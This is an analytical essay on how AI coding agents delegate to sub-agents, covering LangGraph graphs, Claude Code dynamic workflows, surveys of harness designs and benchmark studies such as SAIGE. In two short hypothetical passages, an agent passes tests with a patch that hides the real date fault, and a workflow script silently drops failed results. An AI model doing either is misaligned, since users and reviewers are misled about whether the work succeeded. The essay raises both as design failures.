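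In the graph, the first fix fails because the date was already wrong when it reached the export module. The edge leads back to analysis, the reset node clears the old messages, and the next search may find the date function. The graph recovers because its developer expected some first guesses to be wrong. The parent agent may recover sooner if one of its three children was already looking in the right place. But no edge forces the parent to test again after the fix, so it might rerun the test, start a reviewer, or announce that it has finished.

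If the wrong date instead comes from a payment service whose code is in a different repository, the graph cannot fix the cause, because none of its nodes can open that repository. It repeats the loop until it reaches its limit, or it finds a patch that passes the tests by shifting the date in the export, which hides the fault and may break invoices elsewhere. The parent agent, by contrast, can read a child's report that the date is already wrong when it arrives and start another child on the payment service, provided the harness gives it access. If not, it can tell the user where the fault seems to be. However, it can also spend a lot of time and money investigating unrelated services.

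### What the fixed route gains and loses

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says LangGraph's explicit control makes complicated behaviour easier to reason about, test and debug. The invoice bug example supports this for the route, because the developer can list every path through the graph before running it. But explicit control doesn't make the models' work predictable, since two runs can follow the same path and produce different patches. LangGraph's compile-time check also can't verify that a conditional edge sends each bug to the right place.

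The number of model calls is also easier to bound. Suppose the repair loop allows five attempts. In each attempt, the graph makes at most four searches of ten model calls each, and six further calls to plan, edit and check. One bug can then require at most 5 × (4 × 10 + 6) = 230 model calls. At an average of 20,000 tokens a call, that's 4.6 million tokens. Because the loops are nested, their limits multiply, so doubling the searches from four to eight per attempt adds 200 calls.

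A harness can limit explicit spawning too, but an overall limit stops the run wherever it is. With a limit on each stage, a developer can plan what happens when a stage reaches its limit. For example, when Prometheus runs out of attempts to reproduce a bug, it moves to the route for bugs without a reproduction and still returns a patch.

LangGraph's built-in limit gives only partial protection because it counts steps of the graph. Nodes that run in parallel count as one step, and so does a node that calls a model fifty times. The default limit in current versions is 10,007 steps, which would do little to stop an expensive loop. Prometheus sets its own limits of 30 steps for the bug graph and 150 for the reproduction graph inside it. The inner limit can be larger, presumably because the bug graph counts an entire reproduction run as one step.

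A graph can save its state after every step, so an auditor can look up what the `reproduced_bug` field contained when the program chose its route. LangChain's function for viewing a subgraph's state works when the subgraph is a node or runs inside one, because LangGraph can find it in advance. It doesn't work when a model calls the subgraph through a tool, so the parent agent's team would then have to keep its own record of what happened inside each child.

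Saved state also lets a run resume after an interruption, but LangGraph restarts the interrupted node from its beginning. If that node had already emailed the customer, it will send the email again unless the developer guards against this.

The main drawback of a fixed graph is that it can handle fewer situations, as the payment service showed. Developers can make a graph more flexible in several ways. LangGraph's `Send` feature starts one copy of a node for each item in a list, so a graph can check every changed file without its developer knowing how many there will be. Another feature lets a node in a subgraph jump to a node in the parent graph, such as one that asks a person for help. *CodeR* (2024), an earlier system for fixing reported issues, stored several plans as graphs and had a model choose among them. One plan was a standard sequence of steps, and another went straight to a fix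 for simple issues. These methods make a graph more adaptable, but only in ways its developer planned for.

### Letting the model write the plan

In late May 2026, Anthropic released dynamic workflows for Claude Code, which are a different compromise. The model writes a short program for the task, and the harness then runs it. The model therefore decides how to divide the work before the work begins.

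Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* includes a small script that looks for missing login checks in a web application. It starts one agent to list the relevant files, then one agent per file to examine them, and returns their findings. As Li and colleagues describe the mechanism, the script specifies the parallel stages, their dependencies, and where results are combined. The results stay in the script's variables until the end, so only the final answer enters the main agent's context.

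This script also shows how orchestration code can go wrong. If the agent for one file fails, its entry in the list of results is empty, and the last line removes empty entries. Someone reading the results might assume the missing file is safe. A more careful script would list the files it couldn't check.

Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) lists three problems that these scripts should reduce. A single agent on a long job may stop early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It may favour its own findings when it has to judge them, and it may lose track of the original goal as the harness repeatedly summarises its context. The remedy for stopping early is the most convincing, because a program can loop over all 50 items, although an agent may still do poor work on any one of them. Anthropic supports the argument with examples, such as rewriting the JavaScript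 tool Bun in another programming language, but no measurements. Its launch post, *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, says the plan "stays on track no matter how big the task gets", but a script may keep to a bad plan in the same way.

Anthropic also argues that workflows written by people tend to be generic, since they have to cover every case, while the model can write one for the task at hand. But a workflow that a team has used for a year has been tested in practice, while the model's script may be running for the first time. In Claude Code's ordinary permission modes, the user can read the script before approving it. The harness also limits each run to 1,000 agents in total and, by default, 16 at once.

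Once the script is running, the user can't give it new instructions, though agents can still pause to ask for permission. Anthropic advises users who want to approve each stage to make each one a separate workflow.

Claude Code prevents scripts from reading the clock or generating random numbers, so that when the user restarts a stopped script, it makes the same calls in the same order. An agent that had finished returns its saved answer, but only if every agent before it had also finished. If four agents started and the second failed, a restart runs the second, third and fourth again, even if the last two had finished.

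For the invoice bug, a script might reproduce the fault, start three investigators, make a fix and test it. Suppose all three investigators report that the date is already wrong when it arrives from the payment service. The script can't begin a new investigation unless it has a branch for this, but it can return the reports to the main agent, which can then write another script for the payment service. Anthropic describes a similar pattern in a setting called ultracode, where one request can lead to separate workflows for understanding the code, changing it and checking the change. Shorter scripts give the model more chances to reconsider, but they also put more results into its context.

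A user can save a successful model-written script as a command and run it again on other work. From then on, it is a fixed workflow like any other.

Nous Research's Hermes agent now comes with instructions for working the same way. In *Dynamic Workflow*, Teknium argues that the mechanism worth copying from Claude Code is moving the plan, the loop and the intermediate results into a script, rather than adding more sub-agents.

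### Code that asks an agent for one judgement

A program can also do nearly all the work itself and call an agent only for steps that require judgement. In *Building an internal agent*, Will Larson describes reaching this arrangement with an agent for a company's own staff. Larson had often expected to need sub-agents, but each time found something that felt more natural. Even after adding them, Larson didn't find them particularly important to the team's work. They became "extremely useful" once ordinary code ran the team's workflows and could hand control to a model for "a very specific determination" and then take it back.

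For example, a program that sorts support requests might collect the new ones each morning and remove those that already have an owner. It then starts an agent for each remaining request to find out which team should handle it. The agent may search old requests and read the product's documentation, but it has to answer with one name from a list of teams. The program checks that the name is on the list and assigns the request. A poor answer sends one request to the wrong team but can't change how the program handles the others.

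This arrangement works best when the question is narrow but finding the answer takes some exploration. If everything the model needs fits in one prompt, a single model call can replace the sub-agent. If the right question depends on what the agent finds, a question fixed in advance will be the wrong one. Larson's account covers one team's experience, so it shows that the arrangement can be useful but not how often it beats the alternatives.

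### What the comparisons leave open

Testing whether a nested graph or explicit spawning works better requires an experiment that changes only the mechanism and keeps the model the same. Pan and colleagues, Rombaut, and Li and colleagues don't report one.

At first glance, Pan and colleagues offer the closest comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in Python projects, they list Prometheus at 74.4%, OpenHands at 71.8% and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent at 65.0%, all with GPT-5. But they took the other systems' scores from papers and public leaderboards and didn't rerun them. Prometheus also has a searchable map of the code, a shared store of earlier findings, web search and several attempts at some bugs, and any of these could explain its lead of 13 bugs over OpenHands. OpenHands can delegate, but we can't tell from its score whether it did. Each of these two systems also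 solved bugs that no other system in the comparison solved, 29 for Prometheus and 16 for OpenHands.

Rombaut chose not to run benchmarks because published scores mix the effects of the harness and the model, and suggested that later studies hold the model constant. Li and colleagues ran controlled experiments that compared each product with its sub-agents on and off. Each product used a different model (GPT-5.4 for Codex, Claude Opus 5 for Claude Code and Kimi K3 for Kimi Code), so a difference in results between Claude Code's scripts and Codex's spawning tools could come from the models.

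A team could run a fairer test on its own work. LangChain's standard function for creating an agent produces a LangGraph graph, which a developer can make a node in a larger graph or wrap as a tool for a parent model. Both versions could then have the same token budget and use children with identical models, instructions and tools. The test should include some bugs like the one in the payment service, because if every bug fits the developer's route, the results won't show the disadvantage of fixing that route in advance.

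## Which designs existing systems have chosen

No experiment has settled which way of delegating works best, so builders have made their own choices. Three surveys from 2026 catalogue those choices, mostly from source code. Two stress how much the designs vary, and the third agrees but also argues that nearly every system has arrived at the same basic structure.

### What the surveys counted

Rombaut began in April with 22 candidate systems found through benchmark leaderboards, GitHub popularity and earlier surveys, then narrowed them to 13 that were made for coding, had readable source code and weren't near-copies of one another. Five of the 13 start sub-agents: Codex, OpenCode, OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Cline. A sixth, Prometheus, delegates only through its nested graphs.

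The selection rules probably lowered that count. Rombaut left out MetaGPT and CrewAI because they are platforms for coordinating agents. MASAI, which divides bug fixing among specialised sub-agents, dropped out because its developers had published no code. The sample also includes many research systems. Of the seven agents built mainly for the SWE-bench tests, only OpenHands starts sub-agents, while four of the five built for interactive use do. (The exception is Aider.)

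*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) is a much larger survey, covering 70 projects. Hu found them by searching for terms such as "AI agent" and "vibe coding" and following references from one project to the next, and closed the list on 23 March. Most had at least 500 lines of code. Hu gave each project one label for its main way of using sub-agents.

| Hu's label | What it means | Projects | Share of the 49 that delegate |
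|---|---|---|---|
| None | A single agent | 21 | – |
| Orchestrator-worker | A central coordinator manages specialised workers | 13 | 27% |
| Tool-based delegation | Tool calls with set parameters start the children | 12 | 24% |
| Multi-level recursive | Children can start children of their own | 9 | 18% |
| Basic spawn | Simple child sessions, without structured delegation | 5 | 10% |
| Event-driven | Agents respond to events, without a central coordinator | 5 | 10% |
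| Swarm | Many agents coordinate with no one in charge | 4 | 8% |
| Pipeline | Agents with set roles work in sequence | 1 | 2% |

The commonest type therefore covers only about a quarter of the projects that delegate, and it leads the next by a single project.

Some of these 70 projects are related, so their designs were not all chosen independently. Hu identifies 16 of them as variants of OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people reach through messaging apps, or as related projects. With OpenClaw itself, they make up nearly a quarter of the sample. Designs still vary within this group. Hu classes OpenClaw as recursive and Zeptoclaw as a swarm, while Subzeroclaw has no sub-agents.

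In their July survey, Barbaste and colleagues cover eleven systems, including one from each of four major model companies. Nine support several agents, although Pi does so only through an extension. The survey groups the designs into six patterns, one of which is having no sub-agents. Three of the other five contain one system each: Mistral Vibe, Codex and Claude Code.

Barbaste and colleagues call delegation the part of their corpus that is "most spread out", but they later say the same about safety, so delegation may not be the most varied part. They also chose the eleven systems to differ in design philosophy, maturity and market position, which accounts for some of the variety they found.

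In Rombaut's survey, 38% of systems delegate (46% with Prometheus), compared with 70% in Hu's and 82% in that of Barbaste and colleagues. Rombaut included many research agents and excluded multi-agent platforms, while Barbaste and colleagues concentrated on widely used products, so the increase is not good evidence of rapid growth between March and July. The surveys also overlap, since all three include Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and OpenHands.

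### One shape in many versions

Rombaut sees no dominant pattern of delegation, and Hu's counts support that. Barbaste and colleagues instead emphasize that the coordinator-worker arrangement, in which one agent hands out work to others, "emerges independently" across their corpus. They find it in eight of the eleven systems, or nine if Pi's extension is counted.

This number is based on a broad definition of the arrangement, which covers any case in which a parent starts workers. Elsewhere, the paper uses the term for a coordinator mode that sits on top of the ordinary agent loop. Only three systems meet that narrower definition: Claude Code, Codex and, with the right configuration, Hermes.

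The broad definition has a similar effect on Hu's figures, in which no single type exceeds 27%. Four of Hu's types normally describe a parent that starts children: orchestrator-worker, tool-based delegation, recursive and basic spawn. Hu doesn't add them together, but they cover 39 of the 49 projects that delegate, or about 80%.

Both descriptions are accurate, and which one is more useful depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a typical agent can hand a task to a helper and get an answer back needs only the shared shape. A developer moving a working setup from one product to another will run into the differences, some of which Barbaste and colleagues recorded in July:

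| System | Where a child runs | How parent and child communicate | Levels of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | In the parent's program | The parent waits for the result | One |
| Hermes | In the parent's program, on its own thread | The child returns a summary | One by default, more if configured |
| OpenCode | In a new session linked to the parent's | The child returns its final text | One by default, no fixed limit if the user allows more |
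| Codex | In a separate thread within a recorded tree | Either can send messages during the run | Several, with the harness tracking the depth |
| Pi's extension | In a separate operating-system process | The parent reads the child's output | No limit |
| OpenClaw | In a separate process | A standard protocol carries text, reasoning and tool calls | Several |

Systems differ in whether a sub-agent can start its own sub-agents. For example, a reviewer sub-agent might start another sub-agent to check each problem it finds. Codex allows this if the depth setting permits it, and OpenCode allows it once the user permits nested delegation. Mistral Vibe does not, so a team would have to redesign the job to have the main agent start every checker.

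Systems also differ in what controls delegation. In Codex, the model manages its sub-agents, while in Prometheus, the program determines when work passes from one agent to another. Rombaut compares this with a more general difference among coding agents in whether the user, the program or the model chooses the next step.

The five systems that start sub-agents probably differ less than Rombaut suggests in saying they use "fundamentally different mechanisms". Rombaut emphasizes a different aspect of each one. In Codex, the model decides when to delegate. OpenCode has specialists whose permissions the developers have set, and OpenHands records delegation in the same stream of events as every other action. Gemini CLI gives sub-agents their own turn limits and deadlines, and Cline has two fairly simple tools for delegation. These features show that developers have paid attention to different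 problems, but one system could combine them all.

### How the labels affect the counts

The surveys often give the same system quite different labels.

| System | Rombaut | Hu | Barbaste and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | Specialist roles with set permissions | Basic spawn | Parallel child sessions |
| Codex | A set of tools under the model's control | Multi-level recursive | Thread tree with fan-out |
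| OpenHands | Delegation through the event stream | Event-driven | Parallel child sessions |
| Claude Code | Not included | Orchestrator-worker | Recursive composition |

Barbaste and colleagues put OpenCode and OpenHands in the same group, but Hu puts them in different ones. Claude Code is the main example of recursion in one survey but is outside the recursive group in another.

Some of the disagreement arises because Rombaut describes the delegation system that OpenHands has since replaced. But in both versions a parent agent starts the child, so neither fits well with Hu's definition of event-driven, which has no central coordinator. Hu may have chosen the label because of how information travels through OpenHands.

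Most of the disagreement, however, arises because a system can fit several of Hu's labels at once. "Tool-based" describes how a child starts, "recursive" how deep delegation can go, and "event-driven" how agents communicate. Codex starts children through tool calls, lets them start their own children, and can have a main agent coordinate them all. Hu had to pick one label, but another choice would also have been reasonable.

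The counts are so close that reclassifying a few projects could change which type is most common. OpenCode and Claude Code both start sub-agents through tool calls with set parameters. If Hu had classed both as tool-based, that type would lead with 14 projects and orchestrator-worker would have 12. The largest type would still cover less than a third of the 49 projects, so the finding that no type has a majority is more reliable than the finding about which type is most common.

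Hu's checks support the same conclusion. AI agents helped search the code and collect evidence, and people made the final judgements. Human researchers then reviewed 15 projects and initially agreed on 94% of the entries. If the label for sub-agents had the same 6% rate of disagreement, about four of the 70 projects would be in dispute, enough to change the order at the top.

The other two surveys have similar uncertainties. In their list of patterns, Barbaste and colleagues give Claude Code as the only example of recursive composition. A later catalogue in the same paper defines the term as agents starting sub-agents with copied or linked context, and lists six systems: Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands and OpenClaw, plus Hermes and OpenCode when a user turns the feature on. Rombaut worked alone with considerable help from AI coding assistants, then rechecked 296 claims, confirming 267, correcting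 19 and accepting the remaining ten as minor simplifications. That check catches factual errors such as a wrong line number, but a second reader might still have grouped the systems differently.

It also isn't always clear which sources the researchers used. Hu lists Codex's public code repository as the evidence for Codex, but elsewhere says that case was inferred from a paper or public descriptions. For Claude Code, Barbaste and colleagues used a copy of the source code that had circulated since March without an official release, and they call this the least reproducible part of their study. Hu also relied on a leaked copy. Anthropic had shipped many changes by July, so the surveys' account of Claude Code was already out of date when Barbaste and colleagues published theirs.

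### Why the designs might stay apart

Rombaut explains that coding agents resemble each other in some ways and not in others because designs converge where something outside the developer's control limits the options. Every agent that chooses its own actions needs to read, search, edit and run code, because programming requires all four. Many agents edit files by replacing an exact piece of text, because models make more mistakes with line numbers. Most of the benchmark agents run code in containers, because letting an unattended agent run commands without isolation is too risky.

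Rombaut argues that designs diverge where the best answer is still unknown, such as how to shorten a long context, how to store an agent's history, and which model to use for each step. Rombaut discusses delegation separately, calling it "an active design frontier" because no pattern dominates. Applying the same explanation to delegation therefore goes beyond Rombaut's argument, though it is a natural extension.

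A harness already lets a model request an action and read the result, so the simplest way to add sub-agents is to let the model start one as an action. That could explain why so many systems have a parent agent that calls sub-agents and receives their reports. This design leaves open whether a sub-agent should see the earlier conversation, run in a separate process or have sub-agents of its own. Those choices involve trade-offs between cost, speed and safety, which companies can weigh differently.

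Barbaste and colleagues inferred the priorities of five systems from their code, without interviewing the engineers. Claude Code saves money by letting sub-agents reuse computation that the model has already done for the parent agent. Codex puts more emphasis on isolation and large numbers of sub-agents, and Mistral Vibe on simplicity. Gemini CLI makes it easy to swap a local sub-agent for a remote one. Hermes concentrates on limiting what sub-agents can do.

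A project's choice of delegation may also depend on the rest of its design. Hu found that 85% of orchestrator-worker projects and 78% of recursive ones save information in files, compared with 20% of projects without sub-agents. Agents that share a job need somewhere to keep partial results, so a small tool can't always add elaborate delegation without also changing how it stores its work. The size of this link is uncertain because Hu reports that 73% of all projects combine complex sub-agents with sophisticated memory, although only 70% have sub-agents of any kind.

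Programming language seems to matter less. Hu classes orchestrator-worker, recursive, swarm and event-driven designs as advanced. These designs account for 40% of the TypeScript projects, 42% of the Python projects, 43% of the Go projects and 57% of the Rust projects.

Hu expects the variety to last because projects have competing needs that no single design can meet. A person who wants a small assistant on a laptop has little use for the controls that a bank would demand. This explains why simple and elaborate systems coexist, but it is a weaker explanation of why Codex and Claude Code still differ, since they compete for many of the same programmers.

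### What pulls them together

Competition also gives companies a reason to copy. Barbaste and colleagues compared the code of eight of these companies' systems in April and again in July. They concluded that the earlier similarities had mostly arisen independently, but that many of the new ones came from copying they could trace.

Other systems borrowed most often from Claude Code. Codex adopted its exact names for hooks, the points at which a user's own scripts can run. OpenHands can read Claude Code's plugin format, and OpenCode looks for skills in Claude Code's folders. Codex also has an importer that converts saved Claude Code sessions and settings, so users can switch without starting again.

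Only a few examples of this copying directly involve delegation. The `task` tool in OpenHands resembles Claude Code's, and Hermes's instructions for an agent that manages others are modelled on OpenClaw's, according to the Hermes source code. File formats have also become more alike. Gemini CLI, OpenCode, OpenHands and Pi's extension all let users define a sub-agent in a Markdown file, although Codex uses a different format.

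This copying weakens the claim that the parent-with-workers shape emerged independently. Eight teams arriving at it independently would be good evidence that the shape suits the problem, but their agreement is weaker evidence if several followed a successful product. Anthropic had also recommended orchestrators with workers in public guidance from December 2024. Barbaste and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how far such advice influenced the products, so their claim of "strong evidence of convergent evolution" is overstated.

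Some software connects agents from competing vendors. OpenHands can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI in place of its own agent loop. Omnigent, which the data company Databricks released in June 2026, lets any agent it supports run as a sub-agent of any other. In its main example, an orchestrator running on Claude Code writes no code itself but divides the work among agents from six vendors. Its instructions require an agent from a different vendor to review each piece.

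Connections like these favour a common way to start an agent and collect its answer, but the agents can work differently inside. Omnigent records each agent's capabilities separately, and its common interface still exposes some features that only Claude Code or Codex has. Products rarely use standard protocols to communicate with their own sub-agents. Of the nine systems with sub-agents, only OpenClaw does.

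A design's popularity doesn't prove that it works well, and none of the three surveys ran the systems on a shared set of tasks. Barbaste and colleagues list the developers' own scores on SWE-bench Verified from spring 2026. OpenHands reported 77.6%, Claude Code 72.7% and Codex 69.1%, while Mini-SWE-Agent, which has no sub-agents, reported at least 74%. Like the published scores for Prometheus and its rivals, these depend on both the model and the harness, so they can't rank the designs.

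## Deciding whether a task can be divided

OpenAI's advice to keep interdependent steps with the main agent is sensible but hard to apply, because almost every step in a job depends on an earlier one. The decision should be based on how much one part of the work depends on another. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure that dependence and tests it on coding, research and everyday tasks.

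### Steps, links and bridges

Yuan and colleagues treat a finished run as a graph. Each point is a step, which consists of what the agent has just observed and the action it takes. A link runs from an earlier step to a later one that directly depends on it, meaning that deleting the earlier step from the agent's history would lower the expected value of the later action by more than a set threshold.

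A bridge edge is a link whose removal splits the graph into two separate parts. Suppose a company asks an agent to find the cheapest web host and then write a guide to moving the company's site there. The agent spends twenty steps comparing prices and another twenty writing the guide. While writing, it uses only the name of the chosen host from the price comparison, and it uses that name once, to download the host's manual, so the link between choosing the host and downloading the manual is a bridge.

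If we remove every bridge, the remaining groups of steps are the subtasks, and Yuan and colleagues would give each one to a separate agent. A run with three bridges splits into four subtasks. Debugging often has no bridges. An agent may read a file at step 2, see an error at step 9 and need both at steps 15, 20 and 30, so removing any single link leaves the steps connected.

### What a clean cut saves

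The cost in this model is the amount of history that agents re-read. For a run of *T* steps in which step *i* adds *c*ᵢ tokens, the total is

*C* = (*T* − 1)*c*₁ + (*T* − 2)*c*₂ + (*T* − 3)*c*₃ + …

so each step counts once for every step that follows it. A subtask with its own agent has the same kind of total for its own steps, plus a charge for what it imports. For each bridge leading into the subtask, the charge is the size of the imported result times the number of steps from the one that uses it to the end of the subtask.

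Yuan and colleagues prove that cutting a run at a bridge never raises the total. In the single run, the agent already re-reads the host's name and all the price comparisons at every step from the download onwards. If a second agent does the writing, it still re-reads the name at those steps, which adds no more to the total than before, but it no longer re-reads the comparisons. The same reasoning applies to every further cut at a bridge.

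The proof assumes that someone knows the whole run in advance and divides it in the right places. It also assumes that the agents take exactly the same steps after the division, that no step is wasted, and that the harness doesn't compact the history. Assuming no wasted steps probably understates the benefit of delegating, since real runs contain dead ends that a child can keep out of the parent's context. Assuming the same steps overstates the benefit, because a child often has to rediscover things the parent already knew.

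Suppose each of the forty steps in the web-host job adds 1,000 tokens. A single agent re-reads 1,000 × (39 + 38 + … + 1) = 780,000 tokens. If two agents take twenty steps each, each re-reads 190,000 tokens of its own history. If the first agent also passes the second a 1,000-token result, which the second reads at each of its twenty steps, that adds 20,000 tokens and brings the total to 400,000, nearly half less than for a single agent.

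If each agent needs ten extra steps to find out what the other one knew, each re-reads 435,000 tokens of its own history over thirty steps, and the imported result adds 30,000. The total is 900,000, so dividing the work uses more tokens than leaving it with one agent. In this example, *e* extra steps per agent make the total (20 + *e*)² thousand tokens. Dividing the work still uses slightly fewer tokens with seven extra steps each, at 729,000, but uses more with eight, at 784,000.

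Standing instructions barely affect this comparison, because agents read them forty times in total whether one agent takes forty steps or two take twenty each. Caching makes the saving in money smaller than the saving in tokens. The formula doesn't account for the quality of the work.

### Predicting bridges during a run

An agent has to decide whether to delegate while it is working, but it can't be sure which links are bridges until the run is over. Yuan and colleagues therefore treat the decision as a prediction problem and propose a method called SAIGE. After each step, SAIGE estimates which later steps will need the result. If only one will, and removing the link between the two steps would disconnect the graph as known so far, SAIGE starts a child agent for the work on the other side. The parent waits for the child and can try again if the child fails. Agents store their results where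 others can look them up, so a brief doesn't have to include everything the child might need.

One task in their tests shows how a wrong prediction can do damage. The agents had to compile the game Doom to run in a simulated computer written in JavaScript, and the right compiler settings depended on the simulator's memory layout. In the failed run, the division of the task didn't account for this dependency, so the compiling agent never received the layout. It kept adjusting settings that weren't the problem, while the testing agent kept rebuilding the game and seeing it fail. Giving the compiling agent the layout at the start would probably have prevented this.

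### Results on four benchmarks

Yuan and colleagues tested SAIGE on Terminal Bench 2.1, a set of hard command-line jobs, and NL2Repo, where an agent writes a whole Python library from a description. They also used Deep Research Bench II, which grades research reports against points from experts' reports, and AgentIF-OneDay, a set of everyday tasks. All the methods ran on Codex's harness with at most four agents, and sub-agents could not create their own sub-agents.

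The comparison includes a single agent and three published multi-agent methods. TDAG divides a task, creates an agent for each piece and revises the remaining pieces as results come in. DynTaskMAS builds a graph of tasks and runs the independent ones in parallel. Graph-of-Agents (GoA) has agents refine one another's responses and then combines the responses, so it is closer to debate than to delegation.

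The table gives each score, with the total number of input and output tokens in millions in brackets.

| Model and method | Terminal Bench | NL2Repo | Deep Research | AgentIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro** | | | | |
| Single agent | 76.7 (483) | 48.7 (1,418) | 51.5 (2,812) | 53.6 (191) |
| TDAG | 71.5 (555) | 47.4 (1,577) | 54.4 (3,918) | 59.9 (221) |
| DynTaskMAS | 68.3 (545) | 44.2 (1,401) | 53.4 (3,261) | 65.9 (237) |
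| GoA | 67.5 (637) | 41.0 (1,394) | 48.4 (3,839) | 52.7 (225) |
| SAIGE | 75.5 (511) | 49.2 (1,293) | 55.2 (2,765) | 71.8 (188) |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | | | | |
| Single agent | 77.1 (827) | 54.1 (1,965) | 52.8 (3,032) | 62.3 (239) |
| TDAG | 73.1 (1,007) | 51.2 (2,227) | 54.2 (3,430) | 66.6 (246) |
| DynTaskMAS | 71.9 (1,037) | 52.3 (2,157) | 54.1 (3,275) | 67.2 (261) |
| GoA | 69.1 (1,183) | 45.4 (2,380) | 50.9 (3,697) | 62.8 (258) |
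| SAIGE | 75.1 (938) | 53.3 (2,104) | 55.7 (2,916) | 74.4 (228) |

With both models, the single agent beat TDAG, DynTaskMAS and GoA on the two coding benchmarks, but TDAG and DynTaskMAS beat it on the research and everyday tasks. This reversal is the paper's best evidence that the type of task matters, because it doesn't depend on SAIGE or on a count of bridges.

SAIGE did best on the research and everyday tasks and roughly matched the single agent on coding. The Terminal Bench scores are consistent with 83 tasks attempted three times each. If so, out of 249 attempts, SAIGE succeeded only three fewer times than the single agent with DeepSeek and five fewer with Luna.

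On Deep Research with DeepSeek, SAIGE used fewer tokens in total than the single agent but may well have cost more. It read 60 million fewer tokens but wrote 20 million, compared with the single agent's 7 million, and providers usually charge several times more for output than for input.

The table doesn't include Codex's own delegation feature, so the results don't show how well a current model makes this decision without help.

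### More agents, deeper nesting and a fixed division

Yuan and colleagues also varied the maximum number of agents, using DeepSeek. They compared SAIGE with a version that divides the task before work starts and doesn't change the division afterward.

| Maximum agents | Deep Research, SAIGE | Deep Research, fixed division | AgentIF, SAIGE | AgentIF, fixed division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.2 | 51.9 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
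| 3 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 69.3 | 67.5 |
| 4 | 55.2 | 55.0 | 71.8 | 68.9 |
| 5 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| 6 | 53.7 | 53.0 | 64.0 | 61.0 |

Scores peaked at four agents in every column. Going from four agents to six also raised SAIGE's input on Deep Research from 2.7 billion tokens to 6.3 billion. Yuan and colleagues point out that AgentIF tasks have 2.82 bridges on average, which would divide them into nearly four pieces. This plausibly explains the AgentIF peak, but they give no bridge count for Deep Research, where scores also peaked at four agents.

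Allowing sub-agents to start their own sub-agents lowered scores. With four agents in total, the AgentIF score fell from 71.8 with one level of delegation to 66.4 with two and 63.2 with three. The Deep Research score fell less, from 55.2 to 54.9 and then 52.2. Turning off the shared look-up of results also reduced the AgentIF score, to 66.2.

The fixed division scored only 0.2 points below SAIGE on Deep Research at four agents, but 2.9 points below it on AgentIF, where tasks are more varied. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a fixed plan works poorly on varied tasks as the number of agents grows. Their figures don't support the claim about the number of agents, because AgentIF scores fell by nearly the same amount between four and six agents, 7.9 points with the fixed division and 7.8 with SAIGE.

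This version is also only a rough stand-in for a developer's graph such as the one in Prometheus. It fixes the division before execution, but a developer's graph stays the same across many tasks. This version is probably closer to a script that Claude Code writes for one job.

### How far to trust the bridge count

It is hard to measure how much deleting a step would lower the value of a later action, so after the runs had finished, Yuan and colleagues judged from the meaning of each step whether later work would have failed or needed a retry without it. Two people might draw different links between the steps of the same run, and a different agent might do the same job in an order that has different bridges.

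They argue that coding tasks have fewer bridges than research and everyday tasks, which would explain the reversal in the scores. The published support for this is thin. The only average they report is for AgentIF, and the detailed comparison shows one Terminal Bench run beside one AgentIF run. (Their summary adds some confusion by recommending sub-agents for "sparse bridge-edge structures", although the tasks that benefited had more bridges. "Sparse" makes sense if it means that few links join the parts.)

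Accurate prediction of bridges also doesn't fully explain SAIGE's success. On AgentIF with DeepSeek, SAIGE's combined score for finding real bridges and avoiding false ones was 0.66, about the same as TDAG's, but SAIGE scored 71.8 on the tasks themselves and TDAG scored 59.9. Yuan and colleagues suggest that avoiding false bridges, which SAIGE did better, matters more than finding every real one. But the measure they used to show this divides task scores by tokens, so it partly reflects token use.

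The definition is also stricter than it needs to be. Suppose the writing steps in the web-host job use the host's name twice, once to download the manual and again in the title of the guide. Two links now join the halves, so neither is a bridge, even though the parent would still only need to tell the child the host's name. Someone deciding whether to delegate would do better to ask which results the child would need and whether they would fit in a short brief.

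### A larger comparison with equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by testing many combinations of models and tasks. A January summary with the same title, by Kim and Liu (2026), was based on 180 configurations. The April 2026 version of the paper has 260 configurations, covering six benchmarks, nine models and five arrangements of agents.

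One of the five arrangements is a single agent. In the independent arrangement, several agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In the decentralized arrangement, agents debate. In the centralized arrangement, an orchestrator assigns work to sub-agents and checks the results. The hybrid arrangement also lets the sub-agents message each other. All five had the same prompts, tools and total budget of reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per attempt.

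The centralized arrangement is the closest to a parent with children, and its effect varied enormously.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralized | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.1 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −0.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −1.6 |
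| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −6.6 |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −28.6 |

Kim and colleagues report these differences as percentages of the single agent's score, so the gain on Finance Agent is given as 80.8%. The largest gain on web research was 9.2%, or only about three points, for agents that debated. On PlanCraft, every multi-agent arrangement scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent.

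The records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. For a question about a merger, one agent studied news and regulation, another read company filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting it. In the centralized arrangement, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third did the crafting.

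Coordination also used up the token budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and the centralized arrangement took 27.7. If the budget of 4,800 tokens is spread evenly across turns, the single agent has about 670 tokens per turn and the centralized arrangement has about 170.

These conditions put sub-agents at a disadvantage. The arrangements had to involve several agents even on a three-step task, whereas a parent with a delegation tool could have chosen not to use it. The runs were also too short to fill much of a single agent's context, so the experiment barely tests the main reason vendors give for delegating. The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best available.

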